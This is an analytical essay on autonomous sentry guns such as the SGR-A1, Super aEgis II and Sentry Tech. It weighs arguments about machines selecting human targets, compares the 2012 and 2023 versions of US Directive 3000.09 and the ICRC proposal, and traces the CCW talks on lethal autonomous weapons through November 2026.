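Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot down a missile without waiting for an operator's approval, and hardly anyone objects. A gun that fired at people at a border without waiting for approval would nearly always break the law, and many people think it would be wrong even if the law allowed it. Their arguments concern what sensors can recognise, how much time there is to decide, and human dignity. These arguments lead to different conclusions about some targets, such as a truck with a driver in it.

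### What a sensor can recognise

The argument from recognition has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine should choose targets only if its sensors can measure what makes something a legitimate target.
2. They can do so for a missile, whose speed and course show that it is attacking, but not for a person, whose status depends on who they are, what they are doing and why.
3. So a machine may choose missiles as targets, but not people.

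Mistakes are also less serious when the target is a missile. A missile has no rights, and a navy that shoots one down unnecessarily only wastes ammunition, so it can set its guns to fire when in doubt. A sentry gun with the same setting would kill people who might not be a threat.

But air defences sometimes kill people too. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three coalition airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, misread correct data and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

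These cases show that missiles are not always easy to recognise, but air traffic is still more orderly than the movement of people near a border. Airliners follow known routes and broadcast their identity, and military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them to their own side (the Tornado's seems to have failed). People on the ground, such as a farmer looking for a goat, have no such routes or equipment.

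Human guards also make mistakes. Velez-Green lists laziness, low morale, exhaustion, fear and a desire for revenge among their weaknesses. Guards infer a stranger's intentions from the same sort of evidence that a camera records, so a strict reading of the first premise would rule out guards as well as guns. It would be fairer to compare how often each shoots the wrong person, but no manufacturer seems to have published a trial that tested an autonomous gun on a realistic mixture of soldiers, farmers and defectors.

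Software might one day do better than guards in that comparison, but every gun running the same program would still be likely to make the same mistakes. If the program mistakes a woman carrying a child for a man carrying a weapon, it will do so along the whole fence, whereas individual guards, even tired ones, will make different mistakes. A guard who is unsure can also ask a question or send a colleague to look.

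### Minutes, seconds and a button

A missile flying at 900 km/h covers its last 10 km in 40 seconds. If several arrive together, a crew that had to approve each shot might lose the ship. A person on foot would need nearly ten minutes to walk the 800 metres that the SGR-A1's machine gun could reach, or almost three to run it. On the Gaza fence, operators got permission to fire in under two minutes.

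Velez-Green answers that some attacks by people are urgent too. A sniper can fire again while an operator is deciding, and attackers who cross in waves, or at several points at once, can be too many for one operator to follow. If an operator needs 15 seconds to assess each person, they can assess about ten in the time it takes an attacker to run 800 metres. If forty attackers come, about thirty get through unless the army has more operators or lets the gun fire by itself.

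The attack of 7 October 2023 showed that this exception is real, though an army can also prepare for such an attack by training more operators. The time argument therefore supports a rule about urgent attacks, not a rule about people. When a single figure is at the fence on an ordinary night, the argument removes the main excuse for autonomous mode. It can't explain why a supervised gun may fire at forty drones but not at forty men with rifles.

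Human approval may also be a weak safeguard, since an operator who presses "approve" whenever the software draws a box around someone adds little beyond a delay. Under the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, a "semi-autonomous" weapon may find targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it does not set a minimum time for operators to examine a target before approving it.

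An army could test whether its operators really decide when to fire. Airport security systems insert pictures of fake bombs into X-ray images to check whether screeners notice them. A border unit could disconnect the gun and show operators recorded footage of a child or a returning patrol. If operators approve firing at those targets too, requiring their approval does not protect people from being shot by mistake.

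### Death by sensor match

Christof Heyns, who succeeded Philip Alston as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that letting a machine decide when to use force reduces people to objects. His objection applies even to a gun that never makes a mistake. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may deliberately kill a person without first considering that this is a person, whose death matters.
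2. Software cannot consider that, because it only compares sensor readings with a pattern.
3. In autonomous mode, no human considers it either, at least not for the particular person who dies.
4. So the killing violates that person's dignity, even if they are an enemy soldier whom a guard could lawfully have shot.

Some campaigners prefer the argument from human dignity because better technology cannot answer it. The political scientist Frank Sauer and his colleague Elvira Rosert urged campaigners to put dignity first. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) argues for a binding rule on human control, citing both ethical and strategic risks.

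Artillery is an awkward case for the first premise, because a gunner who shells a trench has usually never seen the people in it and does not consider them individually. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that a commander at least decided to attack those people on that day, while a gun left on for months kills someone nobody made any decision about. This is a good reply, and it applies to landmines too. But a commander who switches a gun to autonomous mode for ten minutes during an assault has decided about as much about the attackers as the artillery officer has about the people in the trench. The argument is therefore much stronger against a gun left on for months than against one used briefly in battle.

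Another objection is that dignity may depend on what happens to the victim, not on who or what fires. Human killers can be contemptuous. Guards on the East German border dragged the dying Wolfgang Vogler away by his legs, and it is hard to believe that a bored conscript pressing a button would have respected his dignity. One answer is that a human can always refuse to fire, and that a society owes people that chance of mercy. The value of that chance varies from place to place. In 2010 the Israeli colonel who trained the operators of the Gaza guns was proud that none of them had ever failed to shoot when required.

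The hardest question is what to do if dignity and safety conflict. If guards on a border wrongly killed ten people a year and an autonomous gun would wrongly kill five, someone who puts dignity first would have to accept five more deaths a year so that a human makes each decision. Some philosophers would accept this because they believe rights are not quantities to add up, though the families of the five might disagree. This choice has not arisen at any real border, since nobody has shown that such a gun would save anyone.

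### Deterrence on the DMZ

Velez-Green argued that sentry guns that fire without waiting for permission would make war in Korea less likely. Critics often say that autonomous weapons make war more likely, because a government that risks machines instead of soldiers has less to lose. Velez-Green reasoned that governments start wars when they expect to gain from them and think they can win, and that a stronger defence makes defeat more likely. Seoul is only about 56 km from the DMZ, so South Korea's thinly spread front-line troops have to hold until reinforcements come. In his view, the guns would help them hold against massed attacks, making an invasion or a smaller raid less tempting.

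He wanted to confine such guns to fixed positions, with too short a range to strike deep into a neighbour's territory, so that nobody could mistake them for preparations to attack. He also wanted an operator to be able to switch off each gun remotely, and a second off switch on the gun itself, though he conceded that these might not save the first person it wrongly shot.

The argument is sound, but the effect it describes is probably small. North Korea's leaders would have to weigh South Korea's army, its artillery and its alliance with the United States, and a few machine guns that fire slightly sooner would hardly change their decision. Deterrence also depends on the other side knowing about the threat. By Velez-Green's own account, South Korea could not have admitted to having an autonomous mode. A secret mode might win a battle but can do little to deter an attack, though rumours of it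 may have a small effect.

A sentry gun that is certain to fire is supposed to deter invaders, but that certainty is dangerous when there is no invasion. North Korean soldiers often cross the demarcation line and usually go back when South Korean troops warn them. If a gun killed one of these soldiers, North Korea would have to guess whether South Korea had intended it, and a hostile government has little reason to believe that a machine was responsible. Even a few deaths can provoke a military response. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were supervising the trimming of a tree at Panmunjom, the United States answered with a show of force that included heavy bombers.

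Sauer quotes the physicist Jürgen Altmann's warning that fast autonomous weapons on both sides "would create strong pressures for fast attack". The warning applies more to armed drones or missiles than to sentry guns. A fixed gun with a range of 800 metres cannot strike first at anything important, and its owner gains nothing by firing it early. The risk on the DMZ is a local shooting that neither side ordered, followed by return fire from people who think they are under attack.

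Having a person decide whether to fire doesn't remove the risk of retaliating for an accidental shot. In May 2020 a South Korean commander ordered his troops to fire back at a North Korean guard post, and the United Nations Command could not establish whether the North's first shots had been deliberate. But the commander could have waited, and his superiors could have told him to wait.

### What the Pentagon changed in 2023

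The American rule on human targets comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. It let certain weapons go through the ordinary approval process and sent all the others to three senior officials, who had to approve them before development and again before use. Weapons that defended a base or a ship under human supervision could take the ordinary route, unless they selected humans as targets. The Department of Defense rewrote this passage in January 2023:

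| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Targets on the ordinary route | All, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| What the weapon defends | "Manned installations" and "manned platforms" | Installations and platforms with people, even if the weapon stands elsewhere; also crewless vehicles and vessels in the field |
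| Kind of attack | "Time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same, but with no such condition for defending crewless vehicles |
| A weapon that selects people | Senior approval | Senior approval |

The updated directive drops the words about humans, but it treats an anti-personnel gun the same way because a person is not materiel. Neither version bans such guns. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and that the update was not a major change, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

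Other parts of the 2023 directive matter more for sentry guns. Its text now requires senior approval for a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, even if users mostly rely on the first. Its flow chart is looser, exempting a system that is "only intended to be used" semi-autonomously. If an army bought a gun like the Super aEgis II and promised never to switch on its autonomous mode, it could cite the chart to argue that the gun didn't need senior approval, but a critic could dispute this using the text.

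The directive also forbids commanders to use an exempted weapon beyond its exemption without specific approval, so an American officer could not simply set an anti-drone turret to pick out people by itself. Claiming to have selected "everyone who crosses the line" in advance would not satisfy the directive either. It requires the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and states that a general class of targets does not count.

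The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on crewless platforms to be unable to choose new targets if they lost their communications link. The 2023 version omits this safeguard. A gun designed to choose targets itself when its cable failed, which some might want after 7 October, would presumably count as having an autonomous mode and be reviewed by the senior officials, who could approve it.

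It is hard to tell how strict those officials would be. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review, Breaking Defense reported. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the department had granted waivers, which the deputy secretary may do in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause explicitly kept the legal review. The 2023 clause does not mention it, although another paragraph still requires one. The United States has also reviewed new weapons for compliance with the law of war as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026).

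The 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September. Three weeks after that deadline, Wood and Hamilton were still discussing a revision as a proposed remedy, and no new version appears to have been made public by early December. The memorandum also requires a yearly review, but it does not mention human targets.

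Congress may put part of the policy into law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive already requires this for every weapon it covers, whatever the target. Unless Congress adds something more specific, the Pentagon will still be able to change its separate policy on human targets by itself.

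### The Red Cross's proposal

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that governments agree on a binding ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons", citing ethical concerns and the need to protect civilians and anyone hors de combat. It also recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict.

Other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits. Governments might restrict them to targets that are military by nature, to places without civilians, and to a set area and length of time, with a person able to step in and switch them off. A warship's gun could meet these conditions fairly easily.

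The ICRC's proposal would ban autonomous anti-personnel guns, however accurate they became. The word "used" extends the ban to an anti-drone turret that soldiers turn on people in autonomous mode. The proposal would not apply to guns whose operators decide on each shot, so Israel could keep its Gaza guns if they work as the army has described. It has no legal force unless governments turn it into a treaty.

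### A truck at the fence

Just Security questioned in July 2026 whether the American categories were precise enough for different kinds of target groups. Vehicles with people inside are a good test. Suppose a truck breaks through a border fence at night and drives towards a small army post. The post's supervised gun has a target profile for vehicles and will fire unless the operator stops it.

The 2012 exception covered "selecting humans as targets". That probably didn't include a gun that selects a truck and does not detect whether anyone is inside, even if whoever set up the gun knew that trucks have drivers. The same passage covered ships' defences against air attack, and attacking aircraft often have pilots. Under the 2023 wording, the truck has to be "materiel", which the Pentagon's military dictionary defines broadly as the items needed to equip and support military activities. A tank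 clearly meets that definition, but it is less clear that a baker's van does.

The ICRC treats a bullet fired through a windscreen as force against a person in the ordinary sense. But its separate limits for weapons aimed at objects would make little sense if objects with crews always counted as people, since most tanks and warships have crews. The table gives the most likely results for the gun at the post, assuming the attack is fast enough to count as time-critical.

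| What approaches | American directive, 2012 | American directive, 2023 | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewless attack vehicle | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval | Allowed within limits |
| Tank with a crew | Probably ordinary approval | Ordinary approval | Probably allowed within limits |
| Armed men in a civilian pickup | Unclear | Unclear | Ruled out if targets must be military by nature |
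| Armed men on foot | Senior approval | Senior approval | Banned |

The recognition argument can explain why four soldiers lose this protection when they climb into a tank, because a tank is far easier to identify than a soldier and civilians don't drive tanks. It also explains why the ICRC's limits group the pickup with the men on foot. The dignity argument can't explain the difference, because a sensor match triggers the fatal shot whether the soldiers are on foot or in the tank. Anyone who takes that argument literally should also object to automatic defences against piloted aircraft, but few of its supporters do.

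Whether an operator has time to check a truck before firing depends on where they first see it. At 60 km/h, a truck takes two minutes to cover 2 km, which is long enough to check. If it swerves towards the gate from a public road 100 metres away, the operator has six seconds. But an army that expects this can put concrete blocks in the road, which stop suicide bombers and also stop drunk drivers without killing them.

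After the truck stops, the driver may climb out, wounded or with raised hands, while the gun is still firing at the vehicle beside him. The gun's software has been tracking a truck and may not detect him at all, but an operator watching the screen would see him get out.

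## How sentry guns became evidence in the killer-robots debate

Writers were citing sentry guns as examples of "killer robots" several years before governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014. The guns made good examples because they had names and photographs, and because their makers had designed them to shoot people. Both supporters of a ban and people who thought one was hopeless cited them, often relying on the same few reports.

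### Early warnings and the "precursor"

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, was among the first to warn about killer robots. In a Guardian article in August 2007, he objected to armies' plans to let robots decide whom to kill. He repeated the warning in February 2008 at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. AFP, reporting on the speech, said that South Korea and Israel already had armed robot border guards, but that so far a person had always had to pull the trigger.

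The second part fits the evidence from the time better than the first. South Korea's year-long test had reportedly ended in failure the previous autumn. Israel had only one system around Gaza, and the army had not yet declared it operational. In 2009 Sharkey helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, all of whom became well-known critics of autonomous weapons.

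The press was less careful. In January 2010, a columnist declared in Common Dreams' *The Age of the Killer Robot is No Longer a Sci-Fi Fantasy* that "the age of the autonomous killer robot has arrived." The column's main examples were drones and SWORDS, an American ground robot. Soldiers operated SWORDS by remote control, but the columnist wrote that it could fire at any target it "chooses". The columnist did concede that most military robots had a soldier at the controls. The column did not mention sentry guns. Later that year, DODAAM showed one that would have been a much better example, the Super aEgis II.

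In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which brought the idea of a ban to a wide audience. In a photo caption from that year, Human Rights Watch called the Korean gun "a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon" that could fire "if a human grants the command". That description matched the most reliable reports of the 2010 trial, in which operators controlled the trigger.

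Calling the SGR-A1 a "precursor" helped the campaign because Human Rights Watch wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons before anyone had them, and it needed an example that was close to autonomous but not there yet. The word was wrong as a forecast about this gun. The SGR-A1 was out of service by 2017, and South Korea invested in automated surveillance. Firing modes that need no human approval did spread, but mainly in turrets built to shoot down drones.

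Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, wrote in his April 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that humans operated Samsung's robots in the DMZ, but that the robots had an "automatic mode". Samsung's spokesman had denied this in 2010, and nobody had published a manual or a test that proved him wrong. Heyns may have been right, but he presented a disputed claim as fact, and later writers could cite it with the UN's authority. He recommended that governments suspend work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules.

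By 2017 some campaigners had become more sceptical of manufacturers. PAX complained that some companies had "inaccurately" called their products autonomous when "automated" would have been more precise, and that some advertised weapons might never be used in practice. It hired a technical consultancy to check its survey and declined to draw conclusions about how much control people had over each weapon. The survey was more cautious than most earlier writing, but it still took many of its descriptions from the companies that sold the weapons.

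### Too late for a ban, or proof that one could work

In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman used South Korea's sentry gun to argue against a ban. They described lethal robots as partly "here or close at hand" and named the gun as an example. They expected armies to add autonomy gradually, with no obvious point at which a treaty could stop them.

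A sentry gun that already tracks people needs only a small change to fire at them on its own. Treaty writers could still draw a clear line at the command to fire, as the US Army did when it removed Spider's override.

Governments can still ban a weapon after it exists. When they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, armies had hundreds of millions of them in stock. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is a closer comparison for sentry guns. Members adopted it in 1995, when a Chinese company was already offering such a laser for sale but hardly any army depended on one. The Super aEgis II was in a similar position in 2015. Its maker said it had a working autonomous mode, but no customer was known to use it.

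Supporters of a ban can therefore draw the opposite lesson from the same gun. If buyers insisted on a human trigger, a treaty requiring one would formalize what they already did without making them give anything up. This argument is stronger for drawing on what armies chose, not just what engineers could build. But it relies on DODAAM's word about a handful of customers, who had a practical reason to worry that the gun might shoot their own staff. Their choice is weak evidence of what an army would want during an invasion. The five countries that left the mine ban had also been content to do without mines until they felt threatened.

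Both sides could accept that DODAAM built a gun that could fire by itself and that its customers asked for one that waited for a human operator, but they disagree about whether such restraint will last. More recent evidence comes mostly from other weapons. By November 2026, activists were saying that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflicts, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If the activists are right, campaigners can no longer call for a ban before such weapons are first used, as they did in 2012, but they can still call for one before the weapons become common.

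### Able to fire alone, or used that way

Whether a sentry gun counts as an autonomous weapon often depends on whether the definition covers what the gun can do or how soldiers use it. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which has worked on the subject since 2017, bases its draft definition on capability. Its *Rolling text* (December 2025) covers systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. The June 2026 draft kept the word "can", and the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) identifies the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition.

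On the last day of the group's final session, in September 2026, its chair explained for the record how delegates should read the definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said it was "framed in terms of capability" and did not depend on a system's primary function or its designers' intended use. The group had considered proposals based on primary function or intended use but had not adopted them. Nigeria was among the countries that supported the focus on capability, according to another UN transcript.

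The table applies the two tests to the weapons that come up most often.

| Weapon | If the test is what it can do | If the test is how soldiers use it |
|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | Unclear, since Samsung denied that it had an autonomous mode | Does not count, going by reports of the 2010 trial |
| Super aEgis II | Counts | Does not count, if DODAAM is right about its customers |
| Sentry Tech, on the Gaza fence | Does not count, on the public evidence | Does not count |
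| Bullfrog | Counts, if reports of its fully autonomous mode are right | Depends on the mode each unit chooses |
| Phalanx, on warships | Counts | Counts when the crew lets it fire by itself |

Israel's guns are the only ones in the table that soldiers are known to have used to kill people at a border, but they do not meet the definition under either test. The Super aEgis II, which has no confirmed victims, meets it if the test is capability. The definition covers guns that can fire without a person's decision, regardless of how many people they have killed.

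A test of what a weapon can do, like the Mine Ban Convention's test of what it was designed to do, is easier to check than a test of how it is used. The disadvantage of a capability test is that a software update could turn a remotely operated gun into an autonomous weapon overnight.

The chair also explained that people choose "a specific group of targets" themselves when, for example, they pick out a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which members to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. An army therefore could not avoid the definition by closing a strip of land and claiming that it had selected everyone inside in advance. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction for semi-autonomous weapons.

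The definition only determines which weapons any later rules would cover. Meeting it does not automatically make a weapon illegal, so a navy could accept the definition without giving up the Phalanx.

### South Korea and Israel in the talks

The two countries that built anti-personnel sentry guns have taken different positions. South Korea told CCW members in 2015 that it was wary of weapons that removed meaningful human control, because they might malfunction and leave nobody accountable. It also did not want the talks to hold back research on civilian robots.

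That position fits Samsung's account of the SGR-A1, and it would have allowed DODAAM to sell a gun with several modes as long as the customer kept a person in control. In 2023 South Korea joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft rules based on the existing law of war. The rules would have prohibited autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, without singling out those that target people. That December, South Korea also voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4.

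Israel has argued that the existing law of war is enough to govern autonomous weapons, and that they might reduce harm to civilians by striking more accurately. It abstained on a resolution about them in 2023. In November 2025 it joined the United States and Russia in voting against a later one in the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

The Gaza guns probably do not explain Israel's opposition, since a rule requiring a human to pull the trigger would still allow them. Israel has more at stake in weapons such as the Harpy, a missile that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then attacks the radar without human approval. PAX reported that Israel Aerospace Industries had sold the Harpy to China, India, South Korea, Turkey and Israel's own forces. South Korea may therefore also have an interest in keeping some autonomous weapons legal, although a ban limited to weapons that target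 people would not affect the Harpy.

### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, opened a military AI research centre with Hanwha Systems. Hanwha Systems belonged to the group that had bought Samsung Techwin, the maker of the SGR-A1. A Korean newspaper reported that the centre would help the country compete in developing autonomous weapons.

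On 4 April more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST in a letter organised by Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

The centre's announced projects covered command decisions, navigation for large uncrewed submarines, aircraft training, and object recognition and tracking. None was a sentry gun. Recognising and tracking objects is most of what a sentry gun's software does, but many civilian products do it too. Reporters still cited the border guns as background. The Guardian described DODAAM's turret as fully autonomous, then mentioned the company's statement that a person had to authorise lethal force, so a reader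 could have taken either the autonomy or the human control as the main point.

KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, replied that the university had no intention of developing killer robots and would not do research that went against human dignity, including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after they announced it.

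They quickly got the promise they had asked for, because a university depends on foreign colleagues in a way that an arms company does not. The promise did not require KAIST to close the centre or end its partnership with Hanwha. It also allowed research on detection and tracking, which Hanwha or anyone else could later connect to a trigger. Outsiders had no agreed way to check how that research was used.

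### What the draft rules said about people

The December 2025 draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully under the law of war, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It would also have required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments were to provide this partly by limiting where and how long a weapon could operate and how many times it could attack. One listed measure was to keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to "military objects".

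A sentry gun bolted to a tower easily satisfies a rule about perimeters. The draft's restriction to military objects was more of a problem for sentry guns, since a person is not an object in the ordinary legal sense. But the draft did not specify whether this restriction excluded enemy soldiers as targets, and it had no clause on weapons that target people.

Campaigners had pointed this out repeatedly. Article 36 (2025), a British group that works on weapons law, named the lack of serious attention to anti-personnel systems as one of two major gaps in the text. It also warned that biased software might endanger some groups more than others. Some participants at a consultation in January 2026 asked for an explicit prohibition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that governments had still not dealt with the issue.

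By then the draft had become weaker. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected that the July version had lost the restriction on targets. It wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus used to carry troops may be a lawful target, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

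The ICRC also proposed a clause that would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording comes almost directly from the Mine Ban Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine but omits the requirement that the weapon explode. A second part of the clause covers any weapon whose target profile represents a person.

Such a clause would largely close the gap between mines and autonomous guns. Because it covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, an army that owned a Super aEgis II might have to remove the autonomous mode rather than just promise to leave it off.

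The ICRC's clause does not seem to have made it into the final report. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says the experts adopted the report on 4 September 2026, while Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, dates the agreement to the next day, a Saturday. Both dates are probably right in a sense, since the chair had "stopped the clock" on Friday evening, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

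Nearly 130 countries accepted the text, but some attached conditions. Turkey said that the report should not become the basis for a binding treaty, and that its references to human control should not require constant direct control of a weapon. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was good enough to start negotiations.

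### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Support for negotiations looked strong. In October, 163 countries had backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Midway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 countries that wanted a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The resolution vote is weaker evidence of support for negotiations, because voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than negotiating a treaty does.

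Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members could block the proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still called for governments to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

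Løvold works with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The result is not in dispute, however. Governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the rules they suggest could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

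Israel's part in this is less clear than Russia's. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents. The first version of CNA's report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), also blamed all three for weakening the agreement. CNA's update about three hours later, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), named only the United States and Russia. Israel's earlier vote makes its opposition believable, but the published accounts do not show that it changed the final wording.

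The agreement therefore does not change the legal status of sentry guns. No treaty specifically prohibits a gun that picks out people and fires at them by itself, and any member of the CCW can block such a treaty in the next round of talks.

Løvold concludes that governments wanting binding rules will have to make them elsewhere, as the supporters of the mine ban did in 1997. They would then not need Russian or American agreement to include the ICRC's clause on weapons that target people. But South Korea and Israel, the only two countries known to have produced anti-personnel sentry guns, stayed out of the mine ban, and a new treaty would not bind them if they stayed out of it too.
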